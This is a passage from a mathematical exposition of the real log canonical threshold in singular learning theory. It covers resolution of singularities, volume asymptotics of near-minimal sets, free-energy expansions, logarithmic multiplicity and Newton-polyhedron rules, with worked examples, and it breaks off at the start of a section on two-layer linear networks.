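Most losses are not products of powers. Even K = w₁² + w₂² is not one in its original coordinates. In polar coordinates, though, it becomes r², with area element r dr dθ. Here k = 1 and h = 1, so the ratio (h + 1)/(2k) is 1, the correct exponent for a quadratic minimum in two dimensions.

There is an algebraic version of this step that works in any dimension. For K = w₁² + … + w_d², take the part of space where w₁ has the largest absolute value and write

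w₁ = s, w₂ = sv₂, …, w_d = sv_d,

with each v_i between −1 and 1. Then

K = s²(1 + v₂² + … + v_d²), dw = |s|^(d−1) ds dv₂ ⋯ dv_d.

The bracket is positive, so only s affects the exponent. The ratio for s is (d − 1 + 1)/2 = d/2. The neighbourhood is covered by d patches of this kind, one for each choice of the largest coordinate. This recovers the regular exponent without using the volume of an ellipsoid.

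The substitution is a blow-up. It replaces the point w = 0 with the set s = 0, whose points correspond to the directions from which one can approach w = 0. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates preserve λ, but that rule does not apply here because the substitution is not invertible at s = 0. We therefore need the factor |s|^(d−1), which measures how much the substitution shrinks volume near the minimum. Without this factor, the exponent would be 1/2 in every dimension.

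Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a finite sequence of blow-ups brings any analytic function into this form near a zero. His theorem, known as resolution of singularities, provides a d-dimensional space M and an analytic map g from M onto a neighbourhood of the zero. The map has the following properties:

- Away from the minimum set, g is invertible.
- Around every point of M that g sends to the minimum set, there are coordinates in which K(g(u)) is a product of powers times a non-vanishing function.
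- In the same coordinates, the Jacobian determinant of g is also a product of powers times a non-vanishing function.
- Points of M that g sends into a closed and bounded set themselves form a closed and bounded set.

The powers in K are even because K is never negative. The last property ensures finitely many coordinate patches are enough. To split ζ between overlapping patches, Lin multiplies the integrand by smooth weights that add to 1. Where the minimum set touches the boundary of W, he resolves K together with the inequalities that define W, so the boundary also follows the coordinate planes in each patch. Far from the minimum set, K stays above some positive constant, so that part of W contributes no poles.

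So ζ is a finite sum of integrals of the kind just calculated, plus a function without poles. It follows that

λ = the smallest ratio (h_i + 1)/(2k_i) over all coordinates in all patches,

m = the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that attain this smallest ratio.

The ratios are positive and rational, and each patch has d coordinates, which explains the restrictions on λ and m in the theorem. Two patches cannot cancel each other's contribution to the largest pole, because for real z slightly above −λ both integrals are positive.

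A function has many resolutions, and some contain unnecessary steps. Grulha (2026), in *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets*, illustrates this by blowing up a point in the plane and then a point of the result. In the normalization used for K = w₁² + w₂², the first blow-up gives the ratio 1 and the second adds 3/2. The smallest ratio is still 1, as it must be, because the definition of V does not involve patches.

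Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but finding one can be hard. Lin wrote in 2010 that his statistical problems were too big for the existing resolution programs.

### From the pole back to the volume

Let D be the coefficient of 1/(z + λ)^m in ζ. The integral with the logarithm shows which density produces that term:

dV(t) ≈ [D/(m−1)!] t^(λ−1) (log(1/t))^(m−1) dt.

Integrating from 0 to ε gives, to leading order,

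V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1), with c = D/(λ(m−1)!).

For K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, ζ(z) = 2/(2z + 1) = 1/(z + 1/2). So D = 1 and c = 2, which agrees with V(ε) = 2√ε.

To justify the step, Lin inverts the Mellin transform, which expresses the density as an integral along a vertical line in the complex plane. Moving the line to the left past a pole adds a term with the corresponding power of t, and the remaining integral is smaller. This gives a single leading power only because all the poles are real. A volume such as √ε (1 + 0.1 sin(log ε)) has exponent 1/2, but its ratio to √ε keeps oscillating between 0.9 and 1.1 as ε → 0, because its zeta function has additional poles at −1/2 ± i. In a resolution, every pole comes from a factor 2k_i z + h_i + 1 or one of its shifts, so it lies on the real axis and such oscillations cannot occur.

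One can also see the result without complex numbers. In a patch with constant factors, set s_i = −2k_i log|u_i| for each coordinate with k_i > 0. The volume element then decays like e^(−λ_i s_i), where λ_i = (h_i + 1)/(2k_i), and the condition K < ε becomes

s₁ + s₂ + … > log(1/ε).

This is the probability that a sum of independent exponential waiting times exceeds T = log(1/ε). For large T, the waiting time with the slowest decay rate, λ, dominates, so the probability falls like e^(−λT). If m waiting times share that rate, the probability gains a factor of T^(m−1). Substituting for T shows that the probability scales as ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1).

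The smaller terms in V come from the other poles. *Oscillatory Integral Decay, Sublevel Set Growth, and the Newton Polyhedron* (Greenblatt, 2009) gives the full expansion as a series of rational powers of ε, each multiplied by powers of log ε up to the (d−1)-th. The weight φ affects only the coefficients.

### The Laplace integral and the free energy

The same number governs the Laplace integral

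Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ e^(−nt) dV(t).

As in the proof of the sum rule, Z(n) behaves like the volume at tolerance 1/n, because e^(−nt) falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around t = 1/n. Inserting the leading term of V gives

Z(n) ≈ cΓ(λ + 1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

For K = w², the right-hand side is √(π/n), the usual Gaussian integral. The volume of the near-minimal set, the largest pole of ζ, and the decay of Z(n) therefore all define the same λ.

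Bayesian statisticians need an integral of this kind to compare models. The free energy of a model on n examples is

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where L_n is the training loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the data, so a lower value means a better model. Watanabe showed that

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded in probability,

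where w₀ minimizes the population loss. The first term measures fit, and λ log n is the penalty for complexity. In a regular model the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models. Ten times as much data adds about 2.3λ to it. For a network with a million weights, this is 1.15 million under the regular formula, but only 2,300 if λ is 1,000.

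This result requires an extra condition beyond the volume law, because L_n fluctuates around L from one dataset to another. Lau and colleagues state this condition, which is called relatively finite variance. All optimal parameters must give the same distribution, and the average log-likelihood ratio between an optimal parameter and w must be at least a fixed multiple of the average of its square. The condition holds if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The volume law doesn't need it, since V depends only on the population loss.

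### Where the theorem comes from

Most of the mathematics is older than its use in statistics. Around 1970, Michael Atiyah and Joseph Bernstein proved that integrals of powers, such as ζ, can be analytically continued. Atiyah used Hironaka's theorem, and Bernstein soon found another proof that avoids it. Later in the 1970s, Alexander Varchenko and V. A. Vasiliev connected the exponents of oscillating and Laplace integrals to the powers that appear in a function's Taylor series.

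*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) credits Watanabe with introducing the threshold into statistics, in work published from 1999 on. The volume law is Theorem 7.1 of his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Questions from Watanabe led the geometer Morihiko Saito to write *On real log canonical thresholds* (2007), which studies the real threshold as a geometric quantity.

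### The smallest local exponent decides the global one

Each patch of a resolution lies over a small part of the minimum set, so λ also has a value at each individual minimum. For a minimum P, let λ(P) be the exponent of the near-minimal volume in a sufficiently small neighbourhood of P. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the minimum set in W. The total volume lies between the largest of their volumes and the sum of all of them, and for small ε the smallest exponent dominates. Hence

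λ = the smallest value of λ(P) over all minima P in W.

If several neighbourhoods share this exponent, the one with the largest multiplicity determines m.

*DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* illustrates the rule with a one-parameter loss that has two minima:

K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴.

Near w = −1 the second factor is about 16, so K ≈ 16(w + 1)² and the local exponent is 1/2. Near w = 1 the first factor is about 4, so K ≈ 4(w − 1)⁴ and the local exponent is 1/4. Adding the lengths of the two intervals gives

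V(ε) ≈ √2 ε^(1/4) + ½ ε^(1/2).

At ε = 10⁻⁴, the interval around w = 1 has length 0.14 and the one around w = −1 has length 0.005. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the lengths are 0.014 and 0.00005. The global exponent is 1/4. Both minima fit the truth perfectly, but the share of the near-minimal set around w = −1 goes to zero as ε does.

The shape of the region can affect the exponent if the minimum lies on its boundary. Lin compares xy² on two triangles with a corner at the origin. The exponent is 2/3 on the triangle 0 ≤ x ≤ y and 1/2 on the triangle 0 ≤ y ≤ x. The second triangle has an edge on the line y = 0, where the function is flattest, but the first touches that line only at the corner. A boundary never lowers the exponent, because cutting away part of a neighbourhood cannot add volume.

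It would be convenient to find the smallest exponent by looking for the minimum where K is flattest, in the sense that its Taylor series starts at the highest degree. Lin conjectured a relation between exponents and these degrees, and inferred from it that the smallest exponent must occur at a point of highest degree. As a rule for an entire region, this fails. Take

K = w₁²[(w₁ − 3)⁴ + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴].

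At the isolated minimum (3, 0, 0), the Taylor series of the loss starts at degree 4 and the exponent is 3/4. At every point on the plane w₁ = 0, the series starts at degree 2 and the exponent is 1/2. The plane has the smaller exponent despite the lower degree because the loss is constant along two directions there, which the degree does not measure.

### The local learning coefficient

The LLC comes from applying the theorem to a small closed ball B around a minimum w*. Lau and colleagues give the corresponding zeta function,

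ζ(z, w*) = ∫ (K(w) − K(w*))^z φ(w) dw, with w running over B,

whose largest pole is −λ(w*). The theorem applies even if better parameters exist outside the ball, which matters for trained networks, since one has no reason to expect them at a global minimum.

How small the ball has to be depends on the loss. For K = w₁²w₂⁴ and w* = (0, 1), a ball of radius 0.5 around w* meets the minimum set only along the line w₁ = 0, where K behaves like a constant times w₁², so the exponent is 1/2. A ball of radius 1.5 also contains part of the line w₂ = 0, which lowers the exponent to 1/4, even though the exponent at w* is still 1/2.

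To derive the free energy formula for a ball, Lau and colleagues assume that no other equally good minimum in it has a smaller exponent than w*. This always holds if the ball is sufficiently small. Suppose Q is another minimum in the interior of the ball. The ball contains a smaller ball around Q, so its near-minimal volume is at least the volume near Q, and its exponent is at most λ(Q). The ball's exponent is λ(w*) by the definition of a sufficiently small ball, so λ(w*) ≤ λ(Q). The assumption therefore restricts only balls of a fixed size, which are the ones available in practice.

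By the same argument, the LLC at a point in a minimum set cannot be larger than at the equally good minima immediately around it, but it can be smaller at special points, such as crossings.

### What happens without analyticity

The theorem can fail for a loss that is smooth but not analytic. On the interval from −1 to 1, let

K(w) = exp(−1/w²), with K(0) = 0.

This function has derivatives of every order, and all of them are zero at w = 0. Its Taylor series there is identically zero, although K is positive everywhere else, so K is not analytic. The condition K < ε holds when 1/w² > log(1/ε), and therefore

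V(ε) = 2(log(1/ε))^(−1/2) for ε < 1/e.

The effective exponent at tolerance ε is 1/(2 log(1/ε)).

| Tolerance ε | V(ε) | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.66 | 0.054 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.47 | 0.027 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.13 | 0.0022 |

The near-minimal set shrinks to a point, but more slowly than any positive power of ε. The effective exponent tends to 0, so no positive λ exists. Near z = 0, the zeta function behaves like 2 − 2√(πz), which has a square-root branch point at 0, so there is no pole from which to read an exponent.

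Analyticity is sufficient for the volume law but not necessary. The loss K = |w| has a kink at its minimum, yet V(ε) = 2ε and the exponent is 1. This exceeds d/2 = 1/2, so the usual upper bound also depends on the smoothness of K. Analyticity matters for neural networks because rectified linear units have kinks, while tanh units are analytic. *DSLT 1* suggests that the results probably extend to non-analytic settings under suitable conditions, but exp(−1/w²) shows that smoothness alone is not enough.

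### Real and complex thresholds

The word "real" in "real log canonical threshold" distinguishes λ from the older complex log canonical threshold. For a polynomial f of complex variables, the complex threshold is the value of s below which |f|^(−2s) has a finite integral near a given zero. The two thresholds can differ even for an ordinary quadratic minimum.

Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, works out the case f = x² + y² + z². Blowing up the origin gives the ratio 3/2, as in the calculation above. Over the complex numbers, f = 0 also has solutions away from the origin, such as (1, i, 0) and its multiples. The complex solutions form a surface on which f vanishes to first order, and this surface contributes the ratio 1, so the complex threshold is 1. The only real solution is the origin, so the real threshold is 3/2, which is the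 value d/2 for a regular minimum in d = 3 dimensions.

Saito and Jaudon both show that the real threshold is never smaller than the complex one, because it is the minimum over only some of the complex ratios. Saito also notes that the complex threshold of a single function never exceeds 1. Learning coefficients can be far larger, so for a large network the complex threshold of K would be almost useless as a lower bound. In this example, the two thresholds agree if we replace the sum of squares with the three functions x, y and z. Jaudon's formula for smooth zero sets gives 3 for both thresholds, and halving it to account for the squares gives 3/2.

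Real thresholds also respond differently to small changes in the function. A sufficiently small change cannot lower the complex threshold at a point, but it can lower the real one. Greenblatt gives an example, simplified from one by Varchenko:

K_t = (x⁴ + tx² + y² + z²)².

- For t > 0, the bracket is an ordinary quadratic minimum to leading order. Its exponent is 3/2, and squaring the bracket halves this to 3/4.
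- For t = 0, the bracket has exponent 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 5/4, so λ = 5/8.
- For t < 0, the bracket changes sign across a surface through the origin. Near that surface K_t is a squared distance up to a constant, so λ = 1/2.

An arbitrarily small change in t can therefore move λ up or down by 1/8, but the volume at a fixed tolerance does not jump. The terms tx² and x⁴ become comparable when x² is about |t|, so the new exponent appears only at tolerances below roughly t⁴. This threshold is about 10⁻⁴ for t = 0.1 and 10⁻⁸ for t = 0.01.

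Grulha's main result is that, in the complex case, the complete volume expansion determines every actual pole of the zeta function, along with its order and leading coefficient. The limiting slope of log V against log ε gives the first exponent. He then finds the power of the logarithm and the coefficient, subtracts that term, and repeats the calculation on the remainder. For f = x⁴ + x²y³ + y⁷, this procedure recovers the first two poles, 5/12 and 3/7. The patches also give a candidate pole at 4/7, but their contributions may cancel, and Grulha leaves open whether they do.

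His expansion has only one logarithmic term for each exponent, which is too restrictive in general. For f = xy on the product of two unit discs, the volume of the set |f| < ε is 2π²ε² log(1/ε) + π²ε², where both terms have exponent 2. The procedure still works if it can return the same exponent twice. It requires only that a function have at most one expansion of this kind, so it also applies to the real volume function V(ε).

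## Logarithmic corrections and multiplicity

When m coordinates tie for the smallest ratio, the volume gains m − 1 factors of log(1/ε). The two-weight network with true slope 0 is enough to show where they come from. Call its weights x and y, drop the constant ½ from the excess loss, and let both run from −1 to 1:

K = x²y².

The condition K < ε means |xy| < √ε. If |x| is below √ε, every y in the square satisfies it. For larger |x|, y must lie within √ε/|x| of zero. Adding up over the four quadrants gives

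V(ε) = 4[√ε + ∫ (√ε/x) dx] = √ε (4 + 2 log(1/ε)), with x running from √ε to 1.

So λ = ½, m = 2 and the prefactor is 2. For a regular loss, the exponent would be d/2 = 1. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the near-minimal set has area 0.22, about 700 times the area for the regular loss x² + y².

### Where the logarithm comes from

The minimum set consists of the two axes. Away from the origin the set is smooth, so the slice formula for smooth minimum sets applies. At (x, 0), the second derivative in the y direction is 2x², so the near-minimal strip there has width 2√ε/|x|. The strip widens towards the origin, and the integral of 1/|x| in the formula for its area diverges at x = 0.

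The formula fails there because it treats the two strips as separate. They merge where the half-width √ε/|x| equals |x| itself, at |x| = ε^(1/4). Every point of the central square with |x| and |y| below ε^(1/4) satisfies |xy| < √ε, so the whole square belongs to the near-minimal set and contributes 4√ε. Outside it are four arms, each with area

∫ (2√ε/x) dx = ½√ε log(1/ε), with x running from ε^(1/4) to 1.

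The four arms and the square add up exactly to V(ε).

An arm can be divided into stretches, each running from distance r to 2r from the crossing. Each stretch is half as long and twice as wide as the next one out, so they all have the same area, 2√ε log 2. An arm contains ¼ log₂(1/ε) stretches, and this count gives the logarithm in V(ε). When ε falls by a factor of 16, each existing stretch shrinks to a quarter of its area, but the central square also halves in width, which leaves room for one more stretch in each arm.

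The exponent λ is ½ at every point of the two axes, so it does not distinguish the crossing from the other points. The local multiplicity does, because it is 2 at the origin and 1 everywhere else on the axes. If we remove a fixed square of half-width ρ around the origin, the remaining area is 8√ε log(1/ρ) once ε is below ρ⁴, with no logarithm of ε. The share of the near-minimal set inside the square therefore tends to 1 as ε shrinks, but very slowly. For ρ = 0.1, it is 18% at ε = 10⁻⁴, 55% at 10⁻⁸ and 90% at 10⁻⁴⁰.

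### Crossings without a logarithm

The minimum set of K = x²y⁴ is the same pair of axes, but the volume has no logarithm. Integrating as before gives

V(ε) = 4(2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2)),

so λ = ¼ and m = 1, as the monomial formula predicts when the ratios do not tie. Along the line y = 0 the strip now has width 2ε^(1/4)/√|x|. It still widens towards the crossing, but the integral of 1/√|x| converges, and integrating the width from −1 to 1 gives 8ε^(1/4), the whole leading term.

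Near any other point (a, 0) on the line y = 0, K is close to a²y⁴ and the exponent is still ¼, so the crossing does not lower it. The valley along x = 0 affects only the smaller term.

A third line through the origin removes the logarithm in a different way. Take

K = x²y²(x − y)².

At distance r from the origin along any of the three lines, the other two factors are each proportional to r, so the strip's width is proportional to √ε/r². The integral of 1/r² diverges like 1/r as r → 0, so most of the strip's area lies near the crossing. The strips merge at a distance of order ε^(1/6), and the merged region has area of order ε^(1/3). Hence λ = 1/3 and m = 1 at the crossing, while λ = ½ elsewhere on the lines. Blowing up the origin confirms this, giving the ratio (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3 for the point and leaving ½ for each line.

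The logarithm appears in the borderline case where all distances from the crossing contribute equally. Lines in a plane are the simplest hyperplane arrangements (collections of flat sets one dimension lower than the surrounding space). *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds* (2024) derives λ and m for hyperplane arrangements in general.

Hypersurfaces that attain the smallest ratio count together towards m only if they meet in one coordinate patch. *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) includes this condition in its statement of the rule. The loss K = (x² − ¼)², for example, has two parallel valleys, at x = ½ and x = −½, each with exponent ½. The valleys never meet, so their areas add and m = 1.

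These hypersurfaces live in the resolved coordinates, so the minimum set itself need not contain a crossing. For example,

K = x²y² + x⁶ + y⁶

is zero only at the origin. Along the x-axis the term x⁶ closes off the strip at about |x| = ε^(1/6), but the strip is still free to run from ε^(1/4) out to that point. The number of doublings between these two distances grows in proportion to log(1/ε), and the leading term is (2/3)√ε log(1/ε). This isolated minimum has λ = ½ and m = 2, like the crossing, with a third of its prefactor.

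Some mathematical papers count multiplicity from 0. Greenblatt uses the word for the power of the logarithm, so x²y² has multiplicity 1 and x²y⁴ has multiplicity 0. Lin counts from 1, as do Lau and colleagues. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) also counts from 1, defining the multiplicity as the order of the smallest pole.

### A product of L weights

Let a network multiply its input by L weights in turn, and let the true function be zero. Without the factor ½,

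K = (w₁w₂⋯w_L)².

Lin proves a rule for products of functions of separate variables. The zeta function of K₁(u)K₂(v) is the product of the two zeta functions, so its largest pole is the larger of their largest poles. If the exponents λ₁ and λ₂ differ, the product has the smaller exponent and the multiplicity that goes with it. If they are equal, the exponent stays the same and the multiplicities add. Each squared weight has λ = ½ and m = 1, so the product of L of them has λ = ½ and m = L, compared with a regular exponent of L/2.

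The exact volume on the cube where every weight runs from −1 to 1 follows from the waiting-time picture. If w is uniform on that interval, −log|w| has an exponential distribution with rate 1. The condition K < ε says that the sum of L such variables exceeds T = ½ log(1/ε), which has probability e^(−T)(1 + T + … + T^(L−1)/(L−1)!). Multiplying by the volume of the cube gives

V(ε) = 2^L √ε [1 + T + T²/2! + … + T^(L−1)/(L−1)!].

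For L = 2 this is the formula for x²y². The leading term is

V(ε) ≈ [2/(L−1)!] √ε (log(1/ε))^(L−1).

The local multiplicity m at a minimum is the number of weights that are zero there. A typical minimum has one zero weight, so m = 1, and only the origin has m = L. Matrix products behave similarly in at least some cases. For deep linear networks whose layers all have the same width, *From Global to Local* (2025) identifies parameters with multiplicity above 1 where many components of the minimum set intersect.

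If the target slope is some t between 0 and 1 instead of zero, then K = (w₁⋯w_L − t)². No weight can be zero at a minimum, so the gradient of the product does not vanish there, and one can use u = w₁⋯w_L − t as a coordinate. The loss becomes u², with λ = ½ and m = 1 for every L. A small target still leaves a trace in the prefactor. For ε far below t²,

V(ε) ≈ [2/(L−1)!] √ε (log(1/t²))^(L−1),

which is the leading term for the zero target with log(1/ε) frozen at log(1/t²). The volume follows the law with the logarithm, roughly, until the tolerance falls to t², and then settles into a pure power. With two weights and t = 0.001, this happens only around ε = 10⁻⁶. Someone who measures at larger tolerances would see a logarithm that the limit does not contain.

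### What the logarithm does to a measured slope

The logarithm does not change the limiting slope of log V against log ε, but it delays the approach to it. In general the effective exponent is about

λ − (m − 1)/log(1/ε),

and the error shrinks only as fast as the logarithm grows. For x²y² the exact value is ½ − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)). That is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.44 at 10⁻⁶, and it comes within 0.01 of ½ only near ε = 10⁻⁴³. The loss x²y⁴ also has a correction, but it is a power of ε. Its effective exponent is already 0.237 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.249 at 10⁻⁸, against a limit of 0.25.

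More weights make the delay worse. For the product of L weights with target zero, the effective exponent is half the ratio of the last term in the bracket to the whole bracket:

| Tolerance ε | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The slopes in all four columns tend to ½ as ε shrinks. With ten weights, the near-minimal set fills 98% of the cube at ε = 10⁻⁴, because a product of ten numbers between −1 and 1 is usually tiny, so the slope there is nearly zero. The approximate formula fails here, giving −0.48, because it requires log(1/ε) to be much larger than m. The slope for ten weights comes within 0.01 of ½ only around ε = 10⁻³⁹⁰.

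The logarithm is also hard to detect in data and correct for. If we measure V for x²y² at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸, the straight line through the two points on a log-log plot has slope 0.435. At 10⁻⁶, halfway between them, the line is only 4% below the true volume. With measurement errors of 5%, we could not distinguish √ε log(1/ε) from a pure power with the wrong exponent. If λ is known, it is better to plot V/ε^λ against log(1/ε), which gives a straight line for x²y² and flattens out when m = 1.

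Estimators based on sampling have the same difficulty. Lau and colleagues draw parameters near the minimum with probability proportional to e^(−sK), where s = n/log n for n examples, and estimate λ as s times the average excess loss. If we ignore the noise in the training loss, this estimate is the slope of −log Z(s) against log s, where Z is the Laplace integral. For x²y² on the square, the slope is about ½ − 1/(log s + 1.96). With a million examples, even a perfect sampler would therefore give 0.42 rather than the true value of ½.

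### Multiplicity in bits and in the free energy

The number of bits needed to single out the near-minimal set is

λ log₂(1/ε) − (m − 1) log₂ log(1/ε) + constant,

apart from terms that vanish as ε → 0. Squaring the tolerance doubles the first term and subtracts another m − 1 bits through the second. At ε = 10⁻⁴, locating the near-minimal set of x²y² within its square takes 4.2 bits, compared with 6.6 for a single quadratic weight within its interval. At 10⁻⁸ the numbers are 9.9 and 13.3.

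A larger m therefore means more volume, and Lin orders the pairs (λ, m) accordingly, with smaller λ first and, among equal λ, larger m first. This ordering holds as the tolerance goes to zero, but a larger m can outweigh a slightly smaller λ until the tolerance is extremely small. With equal prefactors, a minimum with λ = 0.49 and m = 1 has more volume than one with λ = 0.50 and m = 2 only at tolerances below about 10⁻²⁸¹, leaving aside tolerances close to 1.

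The same correction appears in the free energy as −(m − 1) log log n. The double logarithm grows very slowly, from 1.9 for a thousand examples to 2.6 for a million and 3.3 for a trillion. Over any realistic range of n, it looks like a constant, and the expansion already leaves out a random term of bounded size. Lau and colleagues drop the double logarithm in their main text and restore it in an appendix.

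Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, gives an idea of how large the bounded terms are. The criterion, WBIC, estimates the log marginal likelihood, which is minus the free energy, by averaging the log-likelihood over a flattened posterior. Its mean contains −λ log n and a bounded correction but no log log n term, which Imai leaves to future work. In one test, he fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single normal distribution, a case with λ = ¾ and m = 1. WBIC exceeded a direct Monte Carlo estimate by about 1.0 at both n = 50 and n = 200. Increasing m by one would add log log n to the expansion of the log marginal likelihood, which is 1.4 and 1.7 at these sample sizes. For m above 1, the missing term makes WBIC too low, which counteracts the overestimate that Imai corrects.

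Ignoring m is harmless when m − 1 is small compared with λ. For a network with λ = 1,000 and m = 2, the complexity penalty at a million examples is 13,816, and the (m − 1) log log n term reduces it by only 2.6. The random fluctuation of WBIC, which Lau and colleagues give as proportional to √(λ log n/2), is of order 80 in this case and hides the correction. Ignoring m is also harmless when comparing two minima with the same multiplicity, because the term cancels.

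The log log n term matters when λ is small or m is large. For ten weights and the zero function, λ log n is 6.9 at a million examples, while (m − 1) log log n is 23.6. The penalty would then be 6.9 − 23.6 = −16.7, but it cannot be negative, because e^(−nK) never exceeds 1 and so neither does its average over the prior, Z(n). With a uniform prior on the cube, −log Z(n) is actually about 0.2. The constant that the expansion omits matters here as much as the terms it keeps, so one has to use the exact volume.

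## Exponents worked out by hand and for network models

Resolution of singularities always yields the exponent, but it is rarely the quickest method. Some losses keep their form when the coordinates are rescaled, so adding up the volumes of rescaled copies of a single region gives the exponent. For others, the powers in the Taylor series give it directly. Finding the exponent of a linear network takes little more than counting dimensions. For most non-linear networks, only upper bounds are known.

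### A cusp, by adding up shells

The loss

K = (x² − y³)²

is zero on the curve x² = y³, which comes to a sharp point, a cusp, at the origin. Everywhere else the curve is smooth and K grows like the squared distance from it, so the exponent is ½.

We can find the exponent at the cusp by replacing (x, y) with (t³x, t²y), which multiplies x² − y³ by t⁶, K by t¹² and areas by t⁵. Applying this repeatedly with t = ½ to the box |x| ≤ 2, |y| ≤ 1 gives a sequence of nested boxes. The shell between each box and the next is a shrunken copy of the outermost shell. With each step inwards, the shell's area falls by a factor of 32 and the values of K on it fall by a factor of 4,096.

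In the outermost shell the curve is smooth, so the near-minimal area there is about C√ε for some constant C. In the shell k steps further in, a tolerance of ε corresponds to a tolerance of 4,096^k ε in the outermost shell, and the near-minimal area is

C√(4,096^k ε) / 32^k = 2^k C√ε.

Each shell therefore contributes twice as much as the one outside it. The doubling stops when 4,096^k ε reaches order 1, which means 2^k ≈ ε^(−1/12). That shell contributes an area of order ε^(1/2 − 1/12) = ε^(5/12). The shells inside it lie entirely in the near-minimal set, and their total area is also of order ε^(5/12). So λ = 5/12 and m = 1.

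Direct integration over the box gives V(ε) ≈ 7.96 ε^(5/12) − 4 ε^(1/2). The effective exponent is 0.391 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.407 at 10⁻⁸, and its limit is 5/12 ≈ 0.417. The ratio of the volume near the cusp to the volume near a smooth stretch of the curve grows only as ε^(−1/12), so the tolerance ε has to fall by a factor of 10¹² for the ratio to grow tenfold.

The same argument works whenever a rescaling multiplies volumes by t^p and K by t^q. The innermost region then has exponent p/q, and the outermost shell has its own exponent. The smaller of the two is λ, and if they are equal, the volume gains a logarithmic factor. This agrees with the earlier results. For x²y², p/q is 2/4, which equals the shell's exponent of ½, so there is a logarithm. There is none for x²y²(x − y)², because p/q is 2/6, which is smaller than ½.

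### The Newton polyhedron

Each term in the Taylor series of K is a coefficient times a product of powers, such as x²y³, and the exponents are the coordinates of a point, here (2, 3). The Newton polyhedron of K is the convex hull of the points for all terms with non-zero coefficients, together with every point that is at least as large as one of them in all coordinates. The Newton distance is the value of t at which the diagonal (t, …, t) enters this polyhedron.

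Varchenko's rule is λ = 1/t. If K has n variables and the diagonal enters through the interior of a k-dimensional face (k = 0 for a vertex), then m = n − k. Varchenko proved the rule for oscillatory integrals, and Greenblatt proved versions of it for volumes.

| K | Where the diagonal enters | t | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y⁴ | edge from (2, 0) to (0, 4) | 4/3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| x²y⁴ | horizontal edge starting at (2, 4) | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
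| x²y² | vertex (2, 2) | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| (x² − y³)² | edge from (4, 0) to (0, 6) | 12/5 | 5/12 | 1 |

Substituting |x_i| = e^(−s_i), as in the waiting-time picture, shows why the rule works. The volume element then decays like e^(−(s₁ + … + s_n)), and a term with powers α₁, …, α_n is below ε, up to its coefficient, when α₁s₁ + … + α_n s_n > log(1/ε). Most of the near-minimal volume comes from points where the sum of the s_i is as small as these conditions allow. By linear programming duality, the smallest possible sum is log(1/ε)/t, so the volume is of order ε^(1/t), up to logarithmic factors.

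This argument assumes that K is small only where all of its terms are small. The simplest loss that violates this is (x − y)² = x² − 2xy + y². Its polyhedron has an edge from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so t = 1 and the rule gives λ = 1. But the terms cancel along the line x = y, and the near-minimal set is a strip of width √(2ε), so the true λ is ½. Rotating the coordinates so that u = (x − y)/√2 turns the loss into 2u². The polyhedron is now the half-plane where the power of u is at least 2, the diagonal enters it at t = 2, and the rule gives the correct value, ½.

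The rule still holds under Greenblatt's condition, which allows some cancellation between the terms of K. Each bounded face of the polyhedron gives a partial sum, made up of the terms of K that lie on that face, and the condition restricts the zeros of this sum at points where no coordinate is zero. Varchenko's theorem requires the partial sum to have a non-zero gradient at every such zero, which for a non-negative K means that there can be no such zeros. Greenblatt allows zeros of order up to t, where the order is the degree of the lowest non-zero term in the Taylor series around the zero. For the cusp, the partial sum is zero to order 2 along the curve, which violates Varchenko's condition but satisfies Greenblatt's, because t is 12/5. For (x − y)², the order is also 2 but t is only 1, so Greenblatt's condition fails.

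A zero whose order is exactly t can add a logarithmic factor to the volume. For example, (x² − y²)² has λ = ½ and m = 2. The diagonal enters the Newton polyhedron through an edge at t = 2, which alone would give m = 1, but the zeros on the lines x = y and x = −y also have order 2 and raise m to 2. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees confirms this, because the loss becomes 4x²y².

If the condition fails, 1/t is still an upper bound on λ, because the near-minimal set always contains the points where all the terms are small enough. Greenblatt also gives a lower bound of 1/t′, where t′ is the highest order of any such zero. For (x − y)², the lower bound is ½ and the upper bound is 1, and λ is ½.

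In two variables, some choice of coordinates always makes the rule correct. Collins, Greenleaf and Pramanik (2010), in *A multi-dimensional resolution of singularities with applications to analysis*, credit Phong, Stein and Sturm with proving that λ is the smallest value of 1/t over all analytic coordinate systems. This fails in three variables. The function K = (x² + y² − z²)² is zero on a cone, and the smooth points of the cone give λ = ½. The rule gives ¾ in these coordinates, and no smooth change of coordinates lowers that value, because none can flatten the tip of the cone. Collins and colleagues recover a correct rule by also allowing coordinates that cover only part of a neighbourhood, such as a horn-shaped region with its tip at the minimum.

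### The two-layer linear network

The network

y = BAx

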